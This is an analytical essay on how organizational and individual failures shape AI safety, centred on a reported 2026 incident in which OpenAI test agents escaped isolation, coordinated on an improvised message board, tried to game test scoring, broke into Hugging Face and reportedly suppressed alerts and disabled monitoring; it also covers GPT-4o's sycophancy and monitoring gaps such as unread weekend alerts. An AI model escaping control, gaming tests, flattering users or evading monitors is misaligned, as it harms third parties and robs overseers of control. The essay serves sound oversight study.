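In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument based on systems safety, the field in which Nancy Leveson developed STPA. They object that AI developers treat scores such as AUC ("area under the curve", a common measure of a model's performance) as evidence of safety. They list six lessons that organizations keep failing to learn. Organizations underestimate risks, reward the wrong behavior, constantly rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators and users.

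One example comes from banking. A test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department correctly showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the department responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

Barkett and colleagues want safety teams with independent authority to stop a release. Kroll and colleagues are more cautious about remedies. They warn that nobody can install a safety culture the way they would install an operating system. Appointing an official critic may not help either, because experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues know the dissent isn't genuine. Kroll and colleagues describe their list of remedies as incomplete and expect organizations to reduce risk but never eliminate it. They also distinguish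 being allowed to raise a concern from being able to change the outcome, which depends on whether the organization agreed beforehand to treat that kind of concern as decisive.

They reject questions about risk "from AI" itself and regard surprising behavior as normal in any complex system. This approach works well for one of their examples, a hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs because its designers used past spending as a measure of illness. It is less helpful for AI agents that look for ways around their restrictions.

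### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a detailed technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table uses both to show what OpenAI's staff knew before the attack.

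| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting internet access they should not have had | Leaders responsible for security incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
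| July 5 | After agents overloaded a shared internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |

Agents got back onto the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI's staff had seen the first warning signs more than six weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

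Structural secrecy explains much of this. The responders on June 27 knew about the message board, but the leaders handling a more serious incident eight days later did not. Those leaders fixed a security flaw without realizing that agents had been working together to exploit it. OpenAI reports nothing to suggest that anyone hid the information.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's staff had come to see the agents' behavior as normal. People can get used to a problem only if they know about it, and different groups seem to have seen different parts of this one. But cheating by models was already familiar. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem throughout the industry, and most cases involve simple shortcuts such as looking up answers online. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, but they may have taken the June activity for more of the same, or they may have misjudged something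 new.

The decision to resume the tests on July 7 mattered most, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after it. OpenAI describes the testing as routine. Its account of the restart lists the technical fixes but not who approved the decision or what evidence they required. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

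OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads the reasoning that models write out as they work. The software covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved the software after learning what to look for.

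The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions, because OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, the company found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test. Removing these protections was a reasonable way to measure a hazard, but it left OpenAI relying on isolation. The barrier between the agents and the internet depended on the same internal service as the barrier between one agent and another, so both failed once agents learned to misuse that service.

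### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared findings on July 20 and realized they were probably investigating the same intruder.

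OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended. The alert was also partly luck, because the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network was separate from the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face.

Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, staff must respond to the most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test kept running even after responders had confirmed that the agents were misbehaving. The new rule makes doubt a reason to pause, the opposite of what happened at NASA, where doubt was no longer enough to stop a launch. The rule will help only if OpenAI classes the right alerts as severe, and in August the company was still working out how to rank them.

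Most of OpenAI's other changes were technical, such as stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible. The company says its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents. The report therefore gives more detail on how the agents got out than on why staff let the tests continue.

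### Outside investigators and the California lawsuit

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices, confirms the scale of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a legitimate solution.

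By agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine the company's safeguards, investigation or remedies. As a result, independent evidence covers the agents' behavior but not the company's. The main accounts of its conduct come from OpenAI, which has a reputation to protect, and from the state of California, which is suing it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, 2026, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed warnings, broke its own internal policies, and put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The attorney general also writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's report, however, the company's own alert came first, and information from Hugging Face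 then helped connect the two incidents.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

OpenAI's own dates strongly support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. By July 7, its staff had seen agents reach the internet and knew that someone had taken over an internal service during a test. They had good reason to expect another escape, though they could not have predicted that the target would be Hugging Face.

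The claim that OpenAI put growth first is harder to establish. Proving it would require evidence, such as emails, schedules or testimony, that someone kept the tests going to save time. The restart came only two days after OpenAI opened a security incident, which could reflect pressure to keep working or an honest belief that the fix had solved the problem. OpenAI's technical report doesn't settle the question, and the state still has to prove its allegations in court.

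Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. The total does not show how dangerous the testing was, because some cases may have been trivial and nobody has published the number of tests, although METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone.

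Outside oversight also had gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI used it only internally. In OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack, nobody outside the company had a say in whether the tests should continue.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

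On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was too flattering and agreeable, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI soon admitted that releasing it had been a mistake, and FXStreet (2025) reports that the company withdrew it three days after the update.

As Interconnects describes, OpenAI had checked the update with automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on trials by expert testers, and A/B tests, which compare how small groups of users respond to different versions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off.

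OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The testers did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because users had responded well to it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

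The testers' unease was a weak signal, since models often seem odd during development for reasons that are hard to identify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of updates are too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 15% of the rest. The chance that an update is too flattering, given that testers are uneasy, is then

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 17%.

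Many people enjoy flattery, so good A/B results can make it more likely that an update is flattering. Suppose that 90% of flattering updates do well with users, compared with 70% of other updates. If the A/B results and the testers' concerns are otherwise independent, good results raise the chance that the update is flattering from 17% to about 21%. OpenAI treated users' approval as a reason to discount the testers' concerns, but it may have been slight evidence that the testers were right.

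User approval may also have affected the training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said the company had not incorporated user feedback with enough nuance. If OpenAI used approval both in training the model and in deciding whether it was ready, the A/B test was unlikely to catch the resulting fault.

Better technical analysis, such as a good test for sycophancy, might have prevented the release. But people at OpenAI also had to decide which tests to build and whether testers could delay a launch without quantitative evidence. Someone who can say only that a model feels wrong will usually lose an argument with someone who has favorable data. Following Kroll and colleagues' advice to agree in advance on which concerns are decisive would have helped.

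The plaintiffs in seven lawsuits make the more serious claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o itself too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025). If they are right, staff had clearly identified the danger, whereas OpenAI describes only a vague unease before the April update.

### When developers hold back

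Developers sometimes delay their work for safety. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text, so it released a smaller version first and the full one that November. OpenAI took this precaution before any known harm, but it had no commercial product at the time, so the decision is weak evidence of how a company behaves when a delay would mean losing customers.

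The training pause after the Hugging Face attack was more disruptive, because OpenAI moved staff onto security and safety work and accepted delays to its research. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop important work in a competitive market, though OpenAI did so only after an attack on another company. In early July, when the known damage was confined to its own systems, OpenAI resumed testing after two days. Its leaders knew much more by late July, which is a good reason for a longer pause, but they also had to answer for a public incident.

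Kroll and colleagues describe a way to make delays routine. Google and other technology companies use an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail before engineers hold back new features. If a service is supposed to work 99.9% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes of failure. Once the service has failed for that long, engineers can delay a launch without winning a new argument. Executives can usually overrule them, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a review.

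AI developers could set similar limits on agents that break out of their test environments. The comparison is imperfect because an outage is easy to measure and drives away the company's own customers. Much of the harm from an escaped agent may fall on outsiders, so the developer has less reason to set a strict limit or keep to it.

### Would better management have prevented the attack?

Even given all of this, one could still blame the July attack on the models. The agents seldom gave up, and they found previously unknown security flaws. Some wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized and then went ahead anyway. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to respond to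 difficult tasks by attacking another company.

METR mentions improvised message boards in incidents involving agents from developers other than OpenAI, which supports OpenAI's argument that the challenge is common to the industry. But these developers build similar models under similar competitive pressures, so the comparison can't show whether the problems come from the models or the pressures.

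OpenAI also helped create the behavior. The company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings when a task was broken. Agents tampered more often over the course of one of the training runs behind the main model. OpenAI did not intend this, and checking every task in a large training run is difficult. Still, the company decides how much effort to put into those checks and how much misbehavior to accept before it stops a run.

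Better management probably could not have made the models trustworthy by July. Preventing the attack was easier, because OpenAI could have kept the tests suspended or extended its existing monitoring to cover them. Similarly, nobody could have made the methyl isocyanate at Bhopal harmless, but managers could have stored less of it and kept it cold.

This answer may not hold for more capable models. A warning is useful only if the agents can't disable the monitor and someone has time to respond. Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the July attack "a major warning shot" and fears it could be the last. A 30-minute rule would not protect against agents that can hide their plans or finish an attack in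 minutes, and the developer would still have to decide whether to run them at all.

The record supports the view that organizational failures made the July attack more likely, although the models' conduct was also necessary. Of Barkett and colleagues' mechanisms, structural secrecy has the strongest evidence and production pressure the weakest. Nobody yet knows how often the same failures occur without serious consequences. Details of the undisclosed cases among OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control might help answer this, especially if staff noticed some of them early and stopped the run.

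## How much depends on individual people?

OpenAI has not named whoever approved the restart of its cybersecurity tests on July 7, 2026. The name hardly matters for an organizational analysis, because unclear rules and scattered warnings may be enough to explain the decision. An analyst taking the personal perspective (P) would ask whether someone else in that job would have kept the tests suspended.

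### The replacement test

An individual is part of the cause of what happened if another person in the same post, facing the same pressures, would have acted differently. Otherwise, the organizational explanation is enough.

The size of the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(outcome with this person) − P(outcome with the likely replacement).

How much a safety officer affects a decision depends on who the company would actually appoint in their place, and that person will often resemble them. Suppose an officer would approve a doubtful model 90% of the time. If the likely successor would approve it 85% of the time, the choice of officer changes the probability of approval by five percentage points. If the successor would approve it 40% of the time, the change is 50 points.

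The test also identifies people who act outside their role, whom Linstone tells analysts to look for. The former brigadier near Bhopal probably passes, since few factory managers could have telephoned an army commander for help. The heads of the Bonneville Power Administration may not pass, because the law left them little choice about warning the utilities. Linstone also credits individuals, including Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, with decisive roles in choosing the US Army's rifles. He doesn't ask what another Defense Secretary would have done, so McNamara may have taken part without changing the outcome.

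Evidence of how much a decision depended on one person is always indirect, because nobody can rerun the decision with someone else in charge. Useful evidence includes how other people in the same post behaved, how colleagues with the same information disagreed, and whether the rules gave one person a deciding vote.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned five days later. Much of the detail has come out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which several of the people involved testified under oath.

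The board's six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his testimony in October 2025, Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He thought it impossible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he then wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another.

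Dismissing Altman required the votes of four of the six directors, and exactly four wanted him out. If any one of them had been replaced by someone who preferred to wait, the board would have split three to three. By the replacement test, the dismissal therefore depended on each of the four. It may also have depended on Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who supplied most or all of the screenshots in the memo.

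Altman's return looks more like the work of an organization. CTech describes threats of mass resignation, an investor revolt, and an offer from Microsoft to hire Altman and other staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Sutskever changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Most boards would probably have given way under that pressure.

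Even so, not all the directors responded to the pressure in the same way. Executives told them that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would betray its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed. Four directors with Toner's view might have held out, though they could have been left running a company with hardly any staff.

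For a few days, OpenAI also had a real candidate for a replacement leader. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and that the other directors were much more supportive of it than he was. Practical obstacles quickly ended the talks. Drew, a reporter at The Information, notes that the deal could have put Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in charge of OpenAI. The merger would also have removed a leading competitor, so even if the merged company had released its models more slowly, nobody could have credited the difference to Amodei alone.

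How much any of this affected safety is uncertain. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, and had found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The episode is strong evidence that individuals can determine who runs an AI company, but much weaker evidence that a different chief executive would have released different models.

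### The founders' vote at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders in the general vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of that vote and is held by a company the seven co-founders own. Public shareholders divide the rest. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

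Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another holding of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

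Seven people share that vote, so replacing one of them might change little. Assume that a simple majority decides. One founder's choice then matters only if the other six split three to three. If each of the six independently has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, the probability of such a split is

20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³ ≈ 1.5%.

Each founder's importance grows as the group shrinks. If four founders leave, each of the remaining three is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If fewer than three remain for 90 days, the special share disappears. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares.

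The trust is a check on the founders, but it also depends on individual people. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board just before the share sale. The trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors but had left one seat empty, so its directors held only three of the six votes. The board could therefore tie, and Amodei, the chief executive, had the power to break ties.

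Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That would give legal force to what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when staff support for the chief executive prevailed over the directors' formal authority.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions, so replacing either of them could matter a great deal. These voting arrangements affect those decisions only indirectly, by determining who can be dismissed for a bad decision, or for a cautious one made at the shareholders' expense.

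### Resignations and promises of silence

People without a vote can still change an outcome by refusing to go along with it. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as joint head of OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sutskever, the team's other head, left the same week. In his deposition he gave a different reason, "a big new vision" that he thought would suit a new company better, although it was natural at the time to read the two departures as one protest.

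A resignation can also make the next decision less safe if the successor is less inclined to object. Sometimes there is no successor because the company has abolished the post. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 about the company's long-term safety work. SarkariForms reports that OpenAI eliminated both teams responsible for it, and that about half of Campbell's team left instead of taking other jobs there. The main change in such cases is organizational, however strongly the people in those posts felt.

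For years, departing OpenAI employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had asked them to sign an agreement never to criticize it or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance, refused. He estimated that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

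Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The signature shows that he could have known what the documents contained, but not that he read them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

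Kokotajlo passes the replacement test about as clearly as anyone can, because other people had faced the same choice and signed the agreements. The agreements also made interviews less informative. Before May 2024, many former employees had in effect been paid to say nothing critical, so an analyst who heard few complaints could not have concluded that few people had any.

### Whistleblower protection

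In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars the developers it covers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates.

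The special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who came across the AI agents' message board in June 2026 might not have qualified. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The early warnings at OpenAI probably would not have met that standard, although an employee who believed the company was breaking the law could have relied on California's older whistleblower statute.

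SB 53 contains a version of the replacement test. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the employee has to meet.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2, 2026. It covers more people than SB 53, including contractors and former staff, and can protect someone who goes to the press after official channels fail. The EU's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

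Neither system has much of a record yet. California's attorney general must publish anonymized summaries of employees' reports every year from January 2027, and the European protection is only four months old. Even a full count will be hard to interpret, because few reports could mean either that companies are dealing with concerns internally or that employees are still afraid.

### The people who judge the evidence

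A few people decide what the test results mean. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, only one or two executives make the final decision on a release, and outside evaluators such as METR work in small teams with little time.

Each person matters more in a small group. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety argument, independently of the others. Two reviewers would catch it 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), and losing one would cut that to 30%. Ten reviewers would catch it 97% of the time, and losing one would cut that only to 96%. This calculation overstates how reliable large groups are, because colleagues with the same training and employer tend to miss the same things.

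Many of these people also have a financial stake. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer, so both people who then approved releases had large shareholdings. The founders' pledges to give shares away would greatly reduce what they keep, but someone who plans to give shares away still wants them to be worth a lot. Even people who leave can keep a stake. Sutskever still had one two years after he left OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026).

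Outside evaluators face a different temptation. They need a developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records, and the developer could refuse it next time if their report is harsh. METR's blunt findings about OpenAI's agents suggest that evaluators don't always give in to this pressure.

Anthropic's trustees have less of a financial stake and are also less involved in the technical work. Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. They may be well placed to judge whether the executives are trustworthy, but they will have to rely on someone else's interpretation of the evidence about a model.

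### Does competition make leaders interchangeable?

A skeptic could accept all of this and still think that individuals hardly matter, because anyone who lasts as chief executive will make much the same decisions. On this view, if a cautious chief executive delays a model, competitors take the customers, investors lose patience, and the company either replaces them or falls behind.

Altman's return fits this argument, since employees, investors and Microsoft all wanted the company to continue as before. Anthropic's decision to give up its unconditional promise to pause fits it too. Sutskever suggested in his deposition that selection also works on character. He expects whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence to be skilled at using power, and compared choosing that person to choosing between politicians.

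Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence on the other side, because a company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company refused to agree to "any lawful purpose" as the standard for using its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

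The refusal shows that companies can differ, but Amodei may not have made the difference. The founders chose to work together, and another of them might also have refused. Still, by listing his reputation among its business risks, Anthropic treats him as hard to replace, at least commercially.

The skeptic's argument also holds only if someone can remove a leader for being too cautious. Shareholders can't do that at Anthropic while the founders hold 50.1% of the vote. This control gives the founders more freedom to be either careful or reckless, so their beliefs matter more to a risk assessment. They must still attract customers, staff and capital, which probably limits how long they could hold back a model on their own.

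Individuals also helped create the competition. Drew notes that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 over how to run an AI company given the technology's risks. They then co-founded a company that became one of OpenAI's main rivals. A few people's choices can therefore determine which companies compete, even if competition leaves leaders little discretion over an ordinary release.

### Gossip, motive and acceptable evidence

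The personal perspective is the easiest of the three to abuse. It can become a collection of rumors about well-known people, or a way to blame one employee for something almost anyone would have done. The replacement test helps prevent the second abuse. If most engineers on call at OpenAI on June 27 would have let the tests run, the reason is their training and instructions, and an assessor does not need to identify the ones on duty.

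Sutskever's memo made accusations that went further than its evidence. He relied heavily on Murati and did not question several people the memo named as witnesses, because it "didn't occur" to him. He testified that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation. The table applies that standard to four of the claims.

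| Claim | Basis | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever waited for a board that might remove Altman | His own sworn testimony | Good evidence of his intentions |
| Altman told executives conflicting things | Sworn testimony from Murati and Sutskever about their own dealings with him | Usable, alongside Altman's denial that he tried to deceive the board |
| Altman misreported a colleague's opinion about a safety review | Murati's account and screenshots; Sutskever never asked the colleague | A question for the colleague and the review's records |
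| Why Altman left an earlier job | Sutskever heard it from Murati, who was passing on someone else's account | Leave out |

The safety review matters most for a risk assessment, and written records could answer many of the questions about it. Sutskever admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported one.

An analyst should also check where each witness's information came from. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness is four times as likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. One witness raises the claim's probability to 80%, and a second, independent witness raises it to 94%. If the second witness is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 80%. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman contradicted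 himself to different people. Her testimony supports the memo less than it seems, because she was already the memo's main source.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than rumor, but it doesn't settle what happened. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it never ruled on the merits. Witnesses can also have conflicting interests. Sutskever had reason to protect OpenAI because of his $7 billion stake, but also to damage it because of his new company.

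Guesses about motive are the least reliable material. Linstone himself quotes President Kennedy's remark that "the essence of ultimate decision remains impenetrable to the observer". Campbell testified that she signed the letter calling for Altman's return because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Without that testimony, her signature would look like loyalty to Altman. During Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI traced connections from Toner, through a former employer and a marriage, to Anthropic's leadership. A company can reasonably require directors to disclose such connections, but they don't show why Toner voted as she did.

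An assessor often doesn't need to know why people acted as they did. The EU directive protects whistleblowers whatever their motives, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. Similarly, an assessment can record what a person had the authority to do, what they knew at the time, what they did, and how others in that position acted. The best sources are minutes, votes, messages and signed approvals. The assessment should cover a person's private life only where it creates a conflict of interest. Anyone it names should be able to read the passage about them and respond before decision-makers see it. Altman had no such chance with the memo. Sutskever kept it from him because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

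## How could a release decision be assessed from all three perspectives?

Sutskever had about a year to gather evidence about Altman, but someone assessing a release may have only a few weeks, and usually nothing has gone wrong yet. The following fictional case shows how an assessment might work in that time. Its people, figures and interview answers are all invented, so it can't show how often an assessment would find anything.

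### A score just under the threshold

A developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Under the developer's safety framework, a model reaches the threshold for hacking ability if it can solve half of a set of practice break-ins. For any model that reaches the threshold, the developer must have someone respond within an hour, day or night, to every severe alert from its misuse-monitoring software. Testers give the new model 200 practice break-ins, and it solves 92, or 46%.

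Another 200 tasks would probably have produced a slightly different score. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

so the model's true success rate probably lies between 39% and 53%. There is about a 13% chance that it is 50% or higher, provided that the tasks resemble real break-ins and the testers got the best out of the model.

The technical analysts expect about 20 serious attacks a year to get past the model's refusals and filters. When they replayed recordings of earlier attacks, the monitoring software raised an alert for 95% of them. If staff respond to every alert in time, about one attack a year will succeed. The analysts recommend releasing the model.

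### Choosing whom to interview

The assessors are an engineer, a lawyer and a former operations manager, because Linstone warns against a team with only technical training. They choose four organizational perspectives. The safety team ran the tests and knows their weak points. The product team set the launch date and would have to explain a delay to customers. The board can reverse the decision. The regulator can't block the release in this example, but its officials would have to deal with an attack on other companies.

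The assessors also choose two individuals. One is the chief executive, because she makes the final decision and another person in her job might decide differently. To find the other, the assessors ask everyone they meet, "Who would you call if the monitoring software raised an alarm on a Saturday night?" Most people name the same engineer, who moved to a different team in March and no longer appears on the monitoring team's chart.

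The assessors leave out customers, rival developers and likely victims such as hospitals, and list these omissions with their reasons. Leaving out the victims is the hardest choice to defend, because a hospital manager would know a great deal about what a weekend attack would do, even without knowing anything about the model. With more time, the assessors should interview one.

The table gives the most useful question for each person, with a plausible answer and a way to check it.

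| Person | Question | Answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | What would you do with two more weeks? | "Give the model the tools customers will have. We kept it to one try per task." | Run the failed tasks again |
| Monitoring manager | Can you show me the last severe alert from a Sunday? | "I'd have to look. We pick those up on Monday." | The alert log |
| Product manager | What happens if the launch slips? | "We lose about $2 million a week, and the old model stays on sale with the old filter." | Sales forecasts and filter tests |
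| Board member | What have you seen about the model's hacking ability? | "A green box. It passed." | The board's papers |
| Regulator's official | What would you need from the company during an attack? | "Someone who answers the phone and can switch the model off." | The contact list, and who has that authority |
| Engineer | Why do people call you at weekends? | "I used to read the alerts at home. Nobody asked me to, and I stopped when I changed jobs." | The log before and after March |
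| Chief executive | What would make you postpone the launch? | "A score over the line. I won't hold a model back on a feeling." | Her earlier decisions |

### What the interviews change

The monitoring manager's answer sends the assessors to the alert log. In the last quarter, the software raised 26 severe alerts at weekends, and staff opened none of them before Monday. Nobody reads alerts between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, which is 62 of the week's 168 hours. The software still detects 95% of attacks, but the chance that someone stops one is now

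0.95 × 106/168 ≈ 0.60.

About eight of the 20 attacks each year would therefore succeed, instead of one. This assumes that attackers strike evenly through the week and finish before Monday morning. If they discovered the gap, they could attack only at weekends, and all 20 might succeed.

This is cross-cueing, because an organizational fact has changed how the assessors read a technical estimate. The 95% figure accurately measured how often the software raises an alert, but the analysts had mistaken it for how often someone stops an attack.

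The engineer's answer explains why nobody had noticed. The company last tested its response times in January, when she was still reading the weekend alerts at home, and the results were excellent. Nobody falsified them, but the company had come to depend on one person's habit without knowing it, and her successor had no reason to take it up. Disciplining the monitoring team would achieve little, because reading weekend alerts had never been anyone's job.

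The testers then spend four days rerunning the 108 failed tasks with the tools that customers will have. The model solves six more, which raises its score to 49%. The score is still below the threshold, but the chance that the model's true success rate is 50% or higher has risen from about 13% to 39%. The board and the chief executive had seen only a summary with a green box and no margin of error, which matters because the chief executive treats the threshold as a sharp line.

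One answer favors an early release. Tests confirm that the new filter lets through only about half as many harmful requests as the old one, so a delay would leave customers with weaker protection. But engineers say they can fit the new filter to the old model within a day, and the company should do that whether or not it delays the release.

The assessors leave out a tester's secondhand claim that the product manager pushed to have the tests cut short. The project calendar shows that the company fixed the testing dates before it chose a launch date, and the head of testing denies the claim.

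### The page for the chief executive

The assessors keep the perspectives separate, as Linstone advises, and put their own view last. The chief executive would receive something like this.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
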